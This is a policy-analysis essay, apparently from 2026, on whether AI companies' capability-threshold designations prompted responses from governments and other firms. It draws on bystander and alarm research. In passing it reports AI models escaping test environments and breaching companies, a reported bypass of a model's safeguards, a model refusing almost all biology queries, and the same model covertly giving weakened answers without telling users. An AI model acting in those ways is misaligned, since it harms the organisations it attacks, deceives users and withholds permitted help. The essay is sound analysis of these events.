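- Security companies should keep testing defences against the best AI and help operators of critical infrastructure to use it.
- Governments should share intelligence, pay for the defence of essential services that lack staff or money, and impose costs on attackers.
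- Frontier AI companies should provide model access, training and "significant funding" to defenders with few resources.

These requests are sensible, and even direct competitors agreed on them. But the letter specifies no sums of money, deadlines or way to check whether anyone complied. It would not limit the development or release of models that are good at hacking. It calls for giving defenders wider access to such models, which would help hospitals and water companies and also bring business to the AI and security companies that signed.

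The letter is weak evidence of a response to Astra. OpenAI, which had announced the possible crossing, also led the effort behind the letter. The text mentions neither Astra nor any threshold. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, put the letter in the context of AI models escaping their test environments and breaching several organisations. OpenAI had known about Astra's results for at least three weeks when it published the letter, so the results may well have influenced it, but the other signatories could have had plenty of other reasons to sign.

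#### News of the designation

The national press covered the designation on the day OpenAI announced it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* explained that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. The same article covered the coming launch, the limits on access and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI did much to produce that coverage. It told Axios about the possible crossing in August and held a briefing for reporters on 1 September. The amount of coverage a crossing gets therefore depends partly on how much the company publicises it.

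The public explanation of the threshold had not been very accurate either. In December 2025, Axios described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly, but OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI released Astra two days after designating it Critical. Someone who remembered the Axios description might reasonably have expected an outcry, or at least a delay.

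#### The resignation in September

Within a week of the launch, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, drawing attention to the dangers of AI more generally. Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of Coxon's statement. One of them, alignment lead Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

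None of this depended on Astra's score on a hacking test. Samuel Marks, the other employee, cited models that had broken out of test environments and into real companies. Nolan also discusses the two companies' plans to sell shares, which made their attitude to safety more newsworthy.

The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentions a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September to suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists. It does not link the bill to Astra. The bill came within days of the designation, but there was so much other AI news that month that the timing is weak evidence of a connection.

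### Automated research and the November statements

Anthropic publicly raised the subject of automated research months before it said it had met its threshold. On 4 June it wrote that AI might soon be able to build its own successors, and that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing development. Stokel-Walker (2026) recorded a largely sceptical reaction in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, did not think the warning was "a genuine call to slow down", and saw no chance of a slowdown. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share sale days earlier, so sceptics could read the warning as business strategy.

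Anthropic's determination appeared in a revised share prospectus on 10 November, after most of the coverage that can be dated. TechCrunch reported on 2 November that Anthropic expected it might soon meet the threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) covered METR's assessment on 5 November and contrasted the faster development with Amodei's calls to slow down. These stories were about a warning and an outside estimate, so they show interest in the acceleration but not in Anthropic's formal decision.

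The most prominent public criticism came on 18 November, eight days after the determination. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites the prospectus and METR's estimate as evidence that Anthropic was pursuing what it warned about. But it quotes the wording of 2 November, that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its definition, although Anthropic had since said that it did meet it. Even an organisation that follows AI risk closely used the weaker, outdated claim when writing about this subject.

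The institute was promoting a joint statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose contact addresses belong to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. It lists about 90 signatories, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Giansiracusa. They range from campaigners for a pause to founders of AI companies, groups that often disagree about AI. Judging by the titles they gave, none is a serving legislator or regulator.

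The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI, weakening its safety pledges and using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public. It describes itself as a response to the company's public offering and doesn't mention the threshold. Its signatories would probably have objected even if Anthropic's measured acceleration had been 1.5 times instead of about 2.

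The criticism was still about the danger the threshold is meant to detect. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, called on Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and to push for binding laws that would make its competitors stop too. But the statement itself is an appeal to readers to reject Anthropic's approach, and it contains no proposal for a particular rule. The prospectus disclosures served mostly as evidence in an argument about whether the company could be trusted.

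As of 5 December, no legislator or regulator appears to have responded publicly to the determination, though a less prominent response would be easy to miss. Only 25 days had passed, too few to conclude much. At the same point after the Mythos Preview announcement, the US government had held meetings but had not yet issued an order.

### What the polls measured

The record is weakest on public opinion. The available surveys covered AI in general or the people who run the companies, so they can't show how many people noticed any of these crossings.

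Anthropic commissioned an online survey of 51,993 Americans about their general attitudes to AI in November and December 2025, some months after the first biological designations. It plans to repeat the survey regularly. Later rounds might show whether attitudes changed after a threshold was crossed, but they would need a specific question to show why.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* found that about half of US adults considered themselves highly aware of AI, up from 26% in 2022. Pew conducted the survey in February 2026, before the Mythos Preview announcement. By then more than a third of adults were interacting with AI at least several times a day, which could explain much of the increase without any news about dangerous capabilities.

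The best-timed poll is Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026), a survey of 2,000 adults two weeks after that announcement. Anthropic's warning had brought the heads of America's largest banks to an emergency meeting, but half of respondents were not familiar with Amodei, the company's chief executive, and another 24% had neither a favourable nor an unfavourable opinion of him. Familiarity with Amodei is only loosely related to awareness of the model, since plenty of people could have heard of Mythos without knowing who runs Anthropic.

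A useful poll would describe the announcement in plain language, then ask whether people had heard of it and what they thought the government should do. It would also ask about an invented announcement, to identify people who say yes to everything. Running the poll before and after a crossing would separate the reaction to it from the slower change in opinion that Pew recorded.

### The four cases compared

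"None known" in this table means that no such response is apparent from public reports, which is weaker than saying there was none.

| | Biology, 2025 | Mythos Preview, 2026 | Astra, 2026 | Automated research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's claim | Treated as crossed, as a precaution | Dangerous at hacking, but no threshold | Crossed the highest hacking threshold | Threshold met, because of expected models |
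| News coverage | Some national | International | National | National, much of it before the determination |
| Public opinion | No direct data | No direct data | No direct data | No direct data |
| Official statements | Unclear | From the first day, in several countries | None known on the designation before AISI's report, 91 days later | None known |
| New rules or money | Unclear | Executive order after 56 days, export order after 66 | None known | None known |
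| Action by other firms | Similar safeguards, for their own models | Testing and patching of software | Open letter, led by OpenAI | Unclear |
| What else drew attention | Product launches | The decision to withhold the model, then a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | Hugging Face incident, product launch | Share sale, METR's assessment |
| Binding action | None known | On federal agencies, and for 18 days on Anthropic | None known | None known |

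Engagement was strongest for Mythos Preview on almost every measure, and officials engaged most. It was much weaker for Astra, although OpenAI made the more formal claim and Astra was the more capable model. Lack of time doesn't explain the difference, because 95 days had passed since Astra's designation by 5 December, compared with 66 days between the Mythos announcement and the export order.

Officials may have had less left to do by September, because regulators had already warned the banks and the executive order had already created a voluntary route for testing new models. Astra's designation could also have sped up work under that order without anyone announcing it. This explanation is plausible and would make Astra's apparent lack of effect less damning, but it would also mean that the formal threshold added little to a response already under way.

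The binding action had little to do with thresholds being crossed. The executive order's firm requirements applied to federal agencies, which had to improve their own defences. The export order applied to a company, but it followed a report that the safeguards could be bypassed, and it ended within three weeks.

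## The argument that a crossing would lead others to act

Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy partly to influence people outside the company. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had hoped in 2023 that its own staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model and that other companies would adopt similar policies. When a model reached an important threshold, such as being able to support the production of a bioweapon from start to finish, Anthropic would use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to require safeguards too. Some later thresholds would call for safeguards that no company could manage alone, but Anthropic hoped that by then "the world would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help.

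Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer and later joined Anthropic. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives three original goals for the policies: making companies work urgently on safeguards, trying out practices that regulation could later adopt, and building common knowledge about the risks. A large voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) likewise presented the policies as practice for binding rules and described voluntary commitments as likely to be insufficient.

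Most of these goals don't depend on a crossing. A rival can copy a policy, or a legislature can turn it into law, while every model is still far below the thresholds. The theory that a crossing would itself move people is more ambitious, and needs six premises:

1. Companies can fix the threshold in advance.
2. Someone can show that a model has crossed it.
3. The company will say so, and people will believe it.
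4. Others will see the risk as theirs to act on.
5. Acting will be worth the cost to them.
6. Effective measures will be ready in time.

Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky sets the argument out like this, but their accounts rely on each premise. If each of the six premises had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all six holding would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. This somewhat understates the chance that people would act, since they can act without all six holding, as finance officials did over Claude Mythos Preview.

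### Fixing the line and showing that a model has crossed it

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) observed that companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. Under his proposed criteria, a "tripwire" should describe an ability that might arrive fairly soon and would need difficult safeguards. Without those safeguards, the ability should carry a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

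His primer for the Carnegie Endowment shows how precise a threshold could be. It describes an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and suggests setting the threshold at a chance of success above 10%. The companies' own biology thresholds give no success rate.

Even a precise threshold may look wrong by the time a model reaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already done, or nearly done, things that people in 2020 might have chosen as reasons to pause, such as behaving in ways that look deceptive. This may mean that the world ignores its warning signs, or that people in 2020 would have chosen bad ones. It is hard to tell which, because these triggers were chosen in hindsight.

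Karnofsky proposed showing that a model had crossed a threshold with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed could still lack the dangerous ability, but no better test would be available, so he thought people should assume a strong possibility that it had the ability and act accordingly. A cautious company could follow that rule, but a government reluctant to act could still ask for proof that the model had the ability.

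By 2026 Karnofsky thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". The line had to come early enough to prevent companies from imposing significant risk, but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance of succeeding. In biology, the zone of ambiguity kept those two points far apart. They are closer together in hacking, where the evidence is firmer.

### Whether people believe the company

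A company first has to be willing to announce a crossing. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the abilities described by the higher thresholds. If the models had those abilities, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown, which he thought would bring little public benefit. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

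Version 3 of the policy removed much of that pressure, and less than nine months later Anthropic said it had met the automated-research threshold. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that smaller consequences would make honesty easier. A company has good reason not to announce a crossing if doing so forces it to stop. But people also have good reason to believe an announcement with that consequence, so smaller consequences make an announcement less convincing.

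#### Warnings as advertising

A warning can work as marketing even if the person giving it is sincere. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies with enormous valuations have to persuade investors that their technology is very powerful. Warning that it could wipe out civilisation helps them do this, because a product that powerful can presumably also handle routine work such as answering emails. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real and doesn't claim that the warnings are always deliberate advertising. He also notes how little has changed since March 2023, when prominent researchers and executives called for a moratorium on more powerful AI. The warnings evidently didn't deter investors, who have put in hundreds of billions of dollars since then.

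Mythos Preview fits this account fairly well. Marcus points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it called the model too dangerous to release, and that the company sold a version to the public two months later. Forrest, a lawyer, treats the withheld release as enough reason by itself to stop dismissing AI as hype in the column *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, which is the reaction an advertiser would want.

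Companies also choose which alarming details to publish. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares system cards to the side effects listed in a drug commercial, except that AI companies publish the cards voluntarily. It criticizes the GPT-4 card for describing the model's behavior in frightening terms without mentioning the humans' prompts and interventions. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), sees a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

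David Sacks, the White House adviser, suspected a different motive. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, quotes him accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", or using fear to get rules that suit the company. This charge is more damaging to the theory of thresholds than Serazio's. An official who thinks a company is exaggerating to attract investors might still check whether its model is dangerous, but one who agrees with Sacks will become more suspicious whenever the company uses a crossing to argue for regulation, as Anthropic had planned to do.

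#### Restrictions cost money

The natural reply is that a company interested only in advertising would issue the warning and sell the product. Anthropic instead gave up about nine weeks of public sales between announcing Mythos Preview and launching Fable 5. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported the launch on 9 June. Fable 5 refused almost all biology queries. It also gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user, and Fortune (2026) reported a major backlash within hours.

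A restriction is stronger evidence that a company believes its own warning if an insincere company would not have gained from doing the same. An insincere company would gain whenever the publicity was worth more than the lost sales and annoyed customers. A short delay that brings worldwide coverage could easily produce such a gain, so withholding Mythos Preview is only moderate evidence of sincerity. The biology filters are better evidence, because they annoy paying customers every day and attract much less attention. The limits on AI development are harder to interpret, since they could also have hindered competitors.

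TechCrunch's editors had a similar debate in September, according to 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Kirsten Korosec suggested that companies might be showing off without meaning to, since nobody fears losing control of a weak model. Anthony Ha replied that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, had made a professional sacrifice. Sean O'Kane thought that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face looked less like publicity than like signs that companies did not fully understand their own models.

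A company would give up far more to send a signal through a full pause. GovAI thinks a pause could have shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have spurred others to act. Karnofsky thought that in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would instead make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. The reaction to Mythos Preview six weeks later counts somewhat against him, because holding back a single product got officials' attention. It doesn't refute him, since Anthropic kept developing models and had specific software flaws to show people.

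Those flaws are the best answer to the marketing objection. A company's motives are a reason to trust its word less, but its claims can still be true. The engineers who patched Firefox could check each flaw themselves, and the British government had AISI's tests of the model. In biology in 2025, by contrast, outsiders had little to check, and the companies said they were unsure.

People probably also trusted Anthropic less after it dropped its promise to pause. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Anyone who heard that description has less reason to rely on the company's next statement.

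### Whose risk it is

A company that announces a crossing usually announces its safeguards at the same time, so outsiders may reasonably conclude that it has dealt with the problem. The announcement doesn't include guidance on what a health ministry or a rival company should do.

For hacking, it was fairly obvious who else should act. Banks own the computers that an attacker would break into, and financial regulators were already responsible for the stability of banks. Outsiders could have acted on biology too. The primer points out that strict controls on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis might make a weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice. But unlike a bank whose systems are hacked, a company that sells synthetic DNA is unlikely to be the victim of an attack that uses it.

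Karnofsky's criteria for tripwires make the problem harder. He wanted to exclude dangers that society could contain after seeing some early incidents. For example, AI might help fraudsters, but banks would notice the losses and spend more on detection before the damage became too great. Tripwires are for dangers where waiting for the first incident would be too late. That is a sensible way to choose them, but it means a model may cross one before anyone outside the company has suffered a loss. Hacking is partly an exception, since banks had been defending themselves against it for decades.

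### Competition, growth and the cost of acting

An AI company that slows down takes most of the loss itself, while everyone benefits from the lower risk. People often call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which two rivals would both prefer to slow down together, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Karnofsky rejects the comparison and doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem. He says some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

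The table gives one way to express the difference. It ranks the outcomes for a company from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome | In a prisoner's dilemma | If the company prefers a race |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival slows down | 4 | 4 |
| Both slow down | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 3 |
| It slows down and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement that both companies could verify would leave them both better off. A company that prefers a race would reject it. News of a crossing would change that company's behaviour only if the company became worried enough to stop preferring a race, or if a government forced it to slow down.

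Karnofsky does not name the companies he has in mind, so it is hard to check whether he is right. His view also suits Anthropic, because it is a reason to keep going. He adds that the leader of a race is in the best position to propose a draw, which is another reason for Anthropic to stay ahead. The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic later in 2026 don't show how a company would respond to a rival's crossing, because both companies were making decisions about their own models.

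Governments also compete, and many want growth from AI. In February, Anthropic blamed its limited influence partly on a shift in policy towards competitiveness and economic growth, and said safety had not gained meaningful traction at the federal level. This explanation spares the company some of the blame, but it fits President Trump's concern for competitiveness when he cancelled the stricter executive order. Karnofsky had also noticed in policy discussions that officials cared enormously about whether a safety measure would slow the industry.

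The political climate can't explain everything, though. The administration that issued the export order in June had avoided a permanent rule for the whole industry. Evidently a government that dislikes regulating AI may still impose a heavy burden on one American company when it sees a threat to national security.

Most of the official response to Mythos Preview was much cheaper. Writing to banks costs a government almost nothing and doesn't slow any AI company. The banks have to pay for better security, but unlike an AI company that pauses, they get much of the benefit themselves.

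### What governments were being asked to do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that third parties govern all relevant frontier developers. These third parties would decide which companies have to analyse their risks and argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Countries would try to agree on standards of evidence so that companies could not benefit from the weakest country's standards.

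Karnofsky says the recommendations resemble the US Food and Drug Administration's approach, in that developers would have to make the case for safety but could choose how. If political will surged and governments asked him what rules would keep the risk low, he says this approach is the best he could offer, and he couldn't yet give them a list of required techniques.

The proposal is coherent, but no government could carry it out in the weeks after a crossing. A government would have to pass a law, find people who could judge the arguments, and decide how strong an argument must be. Anthropic concedes that there are no well-established organisations even for voluntary outside review of its risk reports.

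The original schedule allowed for some of this delay. In a September 2024 primer, Karnofsky expected one or two years of voluntary commitments, then more emphasis on industry standards and audits. He thought practices might be mature enough for regulation "as soon as two or so years from now", or around September 2026. The first designation came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3. That was eight months after the primer and more than a year before the rules could be ready, even on Karnofsky's optimistic schedule.

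Anthropic also did not have a full set of interim requests. In February 2026 it still listed concrete proposals for a "regulatory ladder", meaning policies that become stricter as the risk grows, among its future goals. It did identify one kind of help that only governments could give. RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states would probably need assistance from the national security community. This assistance would mostly help the company protect its own model.

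Officials worried about hacking could use existing measures, such as telling banks to patch faster, having regulators follow up, and encouraging firms to use the new models to find flaws. These measures did not require a new agency or agreement about what makes an AI model safe.

### Anthropic's verdict

Anthropic gave its policy a mixed assessment in February 2026. It considered the policy a success inside the company, where the need to meet the ASL-3 standard had led to better classifiers. It also credited the policy with encouraging other companies to imitate it, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", although Google DeepMind's took eight months. Some companies had also introduced similar biological classifiers.

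Anthropic said that creating consensus through thresholds had mostly failed, "although there was some of this effect". It attributed this mainly to the zone of ambiguity, which left it unable to make a strong case to others, and to slow government action. It concluded that engagement on safety was not "happening organically as AI becomes more capable or crosses certain thresholds".

Karnofsky explains that the policy worked better inside the company because a public goal backed by leadership gave teams with different priorities a reason to cooperate. Defending a model against jailbreaks takes contributions from many such teams, from the engineers who run the classifiers to the staff who handle customers' complaints about them. He is less sure that this particular goal deserved so much effort, and worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from ordinary security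 improvements. The gap on the contractors' platforms is another reason not to overrate the success.

There is some reason for caution about the verdict, because Anthropic published it to justify weakening its policy, and blaming poor tests and slow governments suited the company. But Anthropic was also admitting that one of its main ideas had largely failed, and the response to the biological designations gives little reason to disagree.

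### Transparency laws and the charge of delay

Defenders of company thresholds can point to legislation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all call for frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. GovAI says the company frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. Karnofsky agrees that having such a policy is a large part of the most promising regulation, but says legislators have not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. In his experience, it is much easier to require what companies already do.

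This is a considerable achievement, but it only weakly supports the theory that a crossing would make others act, because legislators could copy the frameworks whether or not any model had crossed a threshold. It does support Karnofsky's separate goal of testing practices for later use in law.

Critics feared that the frameworks would also delay stronger rules. *RSPs are pauses done right* defended the policies soon after Anthropic published its first one. One commenter on the post worried that the policies would seem adequate to governments when they were not, and another that policymakers would get a misleadingly positive impression. METR received similar complaints from readers and changed its own page in October 2023 to stress that the policies were not a substitute for regulation. A commenter who returned to the discussion later concluded that the voluntary policies had arrived but the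 regulation mostly had not, with the EU's code as a possible exception.

The critics predicted that outcome, but the frameworks didn't necessarily cause it. A government that put growth first might have passed no stronger rules even without them. The frameworks may even have made the first transparency laws easier to pass. The criticism is more convincing about the content of the laws. If legislators mainly require what companies already do, companies have considerable influence over how strict the law will be, and a company that weakens its framework may weaken later laws too. Karnofsky had hoped that governments with strong political will would treat voluntary practices as a minimum and go further, but he recognised that with weak political will, those practices might be the best anyone would get.

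### Why hacking moved officials when biology did not

The table compares the biological designations of 2025 with the two hacking cases of 2026.

| Premise | Biology, 2025 | Mythos Preview | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | Yes, in loose terms | No | Yes |
| Crossing shown | No | No threshold, but strong evidence of ability | Good evidence, with some doubts |
| Company said so and people believed it | Said it as a precaution | Officials took the warning seriously | Said it plainly, and AISI later agreed |
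| Others saw the risk as theirs | Unclear who should act | Banks and their regulators | Largely the same |
| Worth the cost | Unclear | Yes, for better defences | Probably, but much was already under way |
| Measures ready | Few | Patching and existing supervision | Much the same |

A threshold set in advance can't explain the contrast, since the strongest response came without one. Better evidence probably helped, but Astra's evidence was stronger than Mythos Preview's and drew a much weaker response.

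Officials mostly told banks and other organisations to defend themselves. The export order was the main exception. This response also fits the explanation that officials acted because hacking had obvious victims, who could take protective measures and had regulators who could ask them to do so. If officials had acted mainly because they had better proof that the model was dangerous, one might expect them to have put most of the pressure on Anthropic.

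Some rival explanations also fit, but the muted reaction to Mythos Preview's biological abilities counts against all of them. AI was more prominent in 2026 than in 2025. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, while the companies launched the biologically designated models for general use. Anthropic had also talked to US officials in advance. But the year, the company, the withheld release and the access to officials were the same for Mythos Preview's biological abilities.

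Anthropic's emphasis differed between the two cases, and officials may have responded to whatever the company stressed. That explanation fits the comparison about as well as the one based on victims and available measures, and the two overlap. Anthropic could show software companies specific flaws and give them a model to help find more, but it had nothing similar to offer a health ministry.

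## Why a warning can go unanswered

People often hear a warning, accept that it may be right, and still do nothing. Researchers studied this long before anyone set a threshold for AI capabilities, mostly in cases of fire, storms, epidemics and terrorism. Their work suggests that better evidence of danger is often not enough, and that people are more likely to act if someone has told them what to do.

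### The fire-alarm argument and its critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied this research to AI in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He starts with the puzzle that people readily leave a building when they hear a fire alarm but hesitate when they see smoke coming from under a door, even though the smoke is better evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false.

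Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm creates common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on, so nobody risks looking foolish by leaving. He believes people who hesitate when they see smoke are mainly afraid of embarrassment, though they may think they doubt the danger.

He argues that no sign of approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason about as broadly as a person, could serve as an alarm, because people could always dispute what it meant. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier for a machine than many had supposed. Similarly, once models passed biology quizzes, the quizzes looked like poor evidence of danger.

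#### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968). The experimenters asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent to see who would report it.

| People in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant | 75% |
| One participant and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |
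| Three participants | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If people in groups had behaved as they did alone, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Eight groups is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval for the groups' actual reporting rate is about 9% to 76%, so the presence of other people evidently made a large difference.

It is less clear why people fail to act. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, points out in *Beyond fire alarms* that Latane and Darley's preferred explanation, unlike Yudkowsky's, was that people took the calm of those around them as a sign that there was no danger. If that is right, people need better evidence, whereas Yudkowsky's explanation implies that they need permission to act on the evidence they have.

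#### Grace's objections

Grace also doubts that fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and responded readily when a person in a vest told them to leave. These demonstrations are much weaker evidence than a controlled study, but they show that an alarm doesn't reliably free people from the influence of a group.

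Grace suggests several other ways an alarm can help. It can wake people who are asleep. It can give someone a reason to investigate that doesn't depend on their own judgement, or signal that an authority expects them to leave. It can also trigger a commitment, if they said earlier that they would go outside when it rang. An if-then commitment works the same way, because a company makes it before anyone is under pressure to look calm.

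A society can also act without one decisive moment. Grace's examples include the damage to the ozone layer from chemicals called CFCs. A few scientists became worried and investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences supported them in a 1976 report, and bans followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, also began with a few people and spread despite opposition from other scientists.

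Grace has the better account of how alarms work, and the events of 2026 support it. Finance officials summoned banks, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called for ways to slow automated research, and over 100 organisations signed a letter about cyber defence. Plenty of influential people were willing to look alarmed, though embarrassment may have kept others quiet. Those who spoke up agreed much less on what should happen next.

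Later research also limits what the smoke experiment can explain. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a study of how witnesses responded to a police killing, cites a meta-analysis that found no bystander effect in violent or dangerous emergencies. It also describes security-camera footage of public violence in three countries, where someone intervened in nine out of ten incidents. A fight is easy to recognise, but people in the smoke-filled room could tell themselves the smoke was steam. Groups therefore seem most likely to stay passive when the danger is ambiguous. An impressive score on a biology quiz is more ambiguous evidence of danger than a working exploit, so a warning based on it may be more likely to go unanswered.

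### Whether a designation could work as an alarm

A company's declaration that its model has crossed a capability threshold is like an alarm in some ways. The company describes the threshold beforehand, announces the crossing on a particular day, and can tell everyone at once.

Telling everyone at once matters. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, gave participants stories in which two people learned of an event either together or separately. In one story, two neighbours saw a car crash in front of them. When the characters witnessed an event together, participants were about 73% confident even in beliefs six levels deep, which extend the pattern "she knows that he knows that she knows". They were much less confident when the characters learned of it separately.

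Common knowledge also changes what people do. Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, offered participants a joint venture that was risky unless their partner also took part. More of them tried it when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs than when a messenger told each partner about them.

By this standard, Anthropic's determination on automated research was a poor alarm, because the company put it in a revised share prospectus. OpenAI announced Astra's designation much more publicly and still drew little official response, so a lack of publicity can't be the only reason warnings go unanswered.

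#### When common knowledge makes people wait

Common knowledge can discourage action when one volunteer is enough. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016) describes experiments in which participants in groups of two or five could help a fictional person who needed at least one volunteer. When everyone knew that everyone knew about the request, people in the larger groups were less likely to help. They seemed to hold back when they expected someone else to feel obliged.

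Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that helping costs a person 1, and that everyone loses 10 if nobody helps. Let n be the number of people and q the probability that any one of them does nothing. If everyone follows the same strategy and nobody can gain by changing it, the cost of helping must equal the expected loss from staying out:

1 = 10 × qⁿ⁻¹

The table gives the solution for three group sizes.

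| People who could help | Chance that each helps | Chance that nobody helps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% |
| 20 | 11% | 9% |

Adding potential helpers makes it more likely that nobody helps, even when all of them understand the danger. This could easily happen among governments and regulators that learn a threshold has been crossed, since each can expect another with more staff or closer ties to the company to deal with it. Making one body responsible for responding would help, but a more forceful warning would not.

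Some responses to AI require many people to act together. For example, a company might slow down only if it were sure its rivals would too. A public signal could help in that case, provided the rivals wanted a joint slowdown. But even if a designation helps people coordinate, everyone may still wait for someone else to write the first rule.

### Two official alert scales

Governments and international bodies have tried to solve these problems with official levels of alert. Two well-known scales failed in different ways.

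#### The American terror colours

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism, from green (low) to red (severe). In 2009 a task force reviewed the scale for the Homeland Security Advisory Council. The council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records the task force's finding that the scale had worked reasonably well for emergency services and other institutions, which had a fairly clear idea of what each level required of them, but had communicated poorly with the public.

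An ordinary person who heard that the level had risen to orange could do little except worry. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2009) called an alert ineffective if it creates vague dread without giving people anything to do. The Heritage Foundation's *The Current Threat Level* cites estimates that each move to orange also cost the federal government $1 billion a week.

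According to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-9/11 National Threat Notification Efforts*, several government organisations made public statements around each rise in the threat level, and they often disagreed about the threat or when an attack might come. The public became less inclined to believe any of them.

The task force noticed that the threat level went up more easily than it came down. One council member thought that New York and Washington had been at orange almost continuously since 2001, which made the level less meaningful. In November 2010 the Department of Homeland Security still rated the national threat as elevated, the middle level, and the threat to airlines as high. Two months later, *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April* (Thomas and Ryan, 2011) reported that the government would replace the colours with more specific alerts.

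This problem is worse for capability thresholds. A terrorist plot can end, but once one frontier model has crossed a threshold, most of its successors will too. By the third or fourth designation, people may see it as a routine part of a product launch.

#### The pandemic phases of 2009

The World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase scale for pandemic influenza, and governments had built plans around it. Some had vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared Phase 6, a full pandemic. Reaching that level therefore triggered action, which the terror-alert colours never did for the public.

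The WHO declared Phase 6 for the H1N1 "swine flu" virus in June 2009. By then, according to a newspaper report on the response (Huang, 2010), the virus had infected nearly 30,000 people in 74 countries and killed 144 of them, a death rate below 0.5%. Many people had expected a pandemic to be much deadlier.

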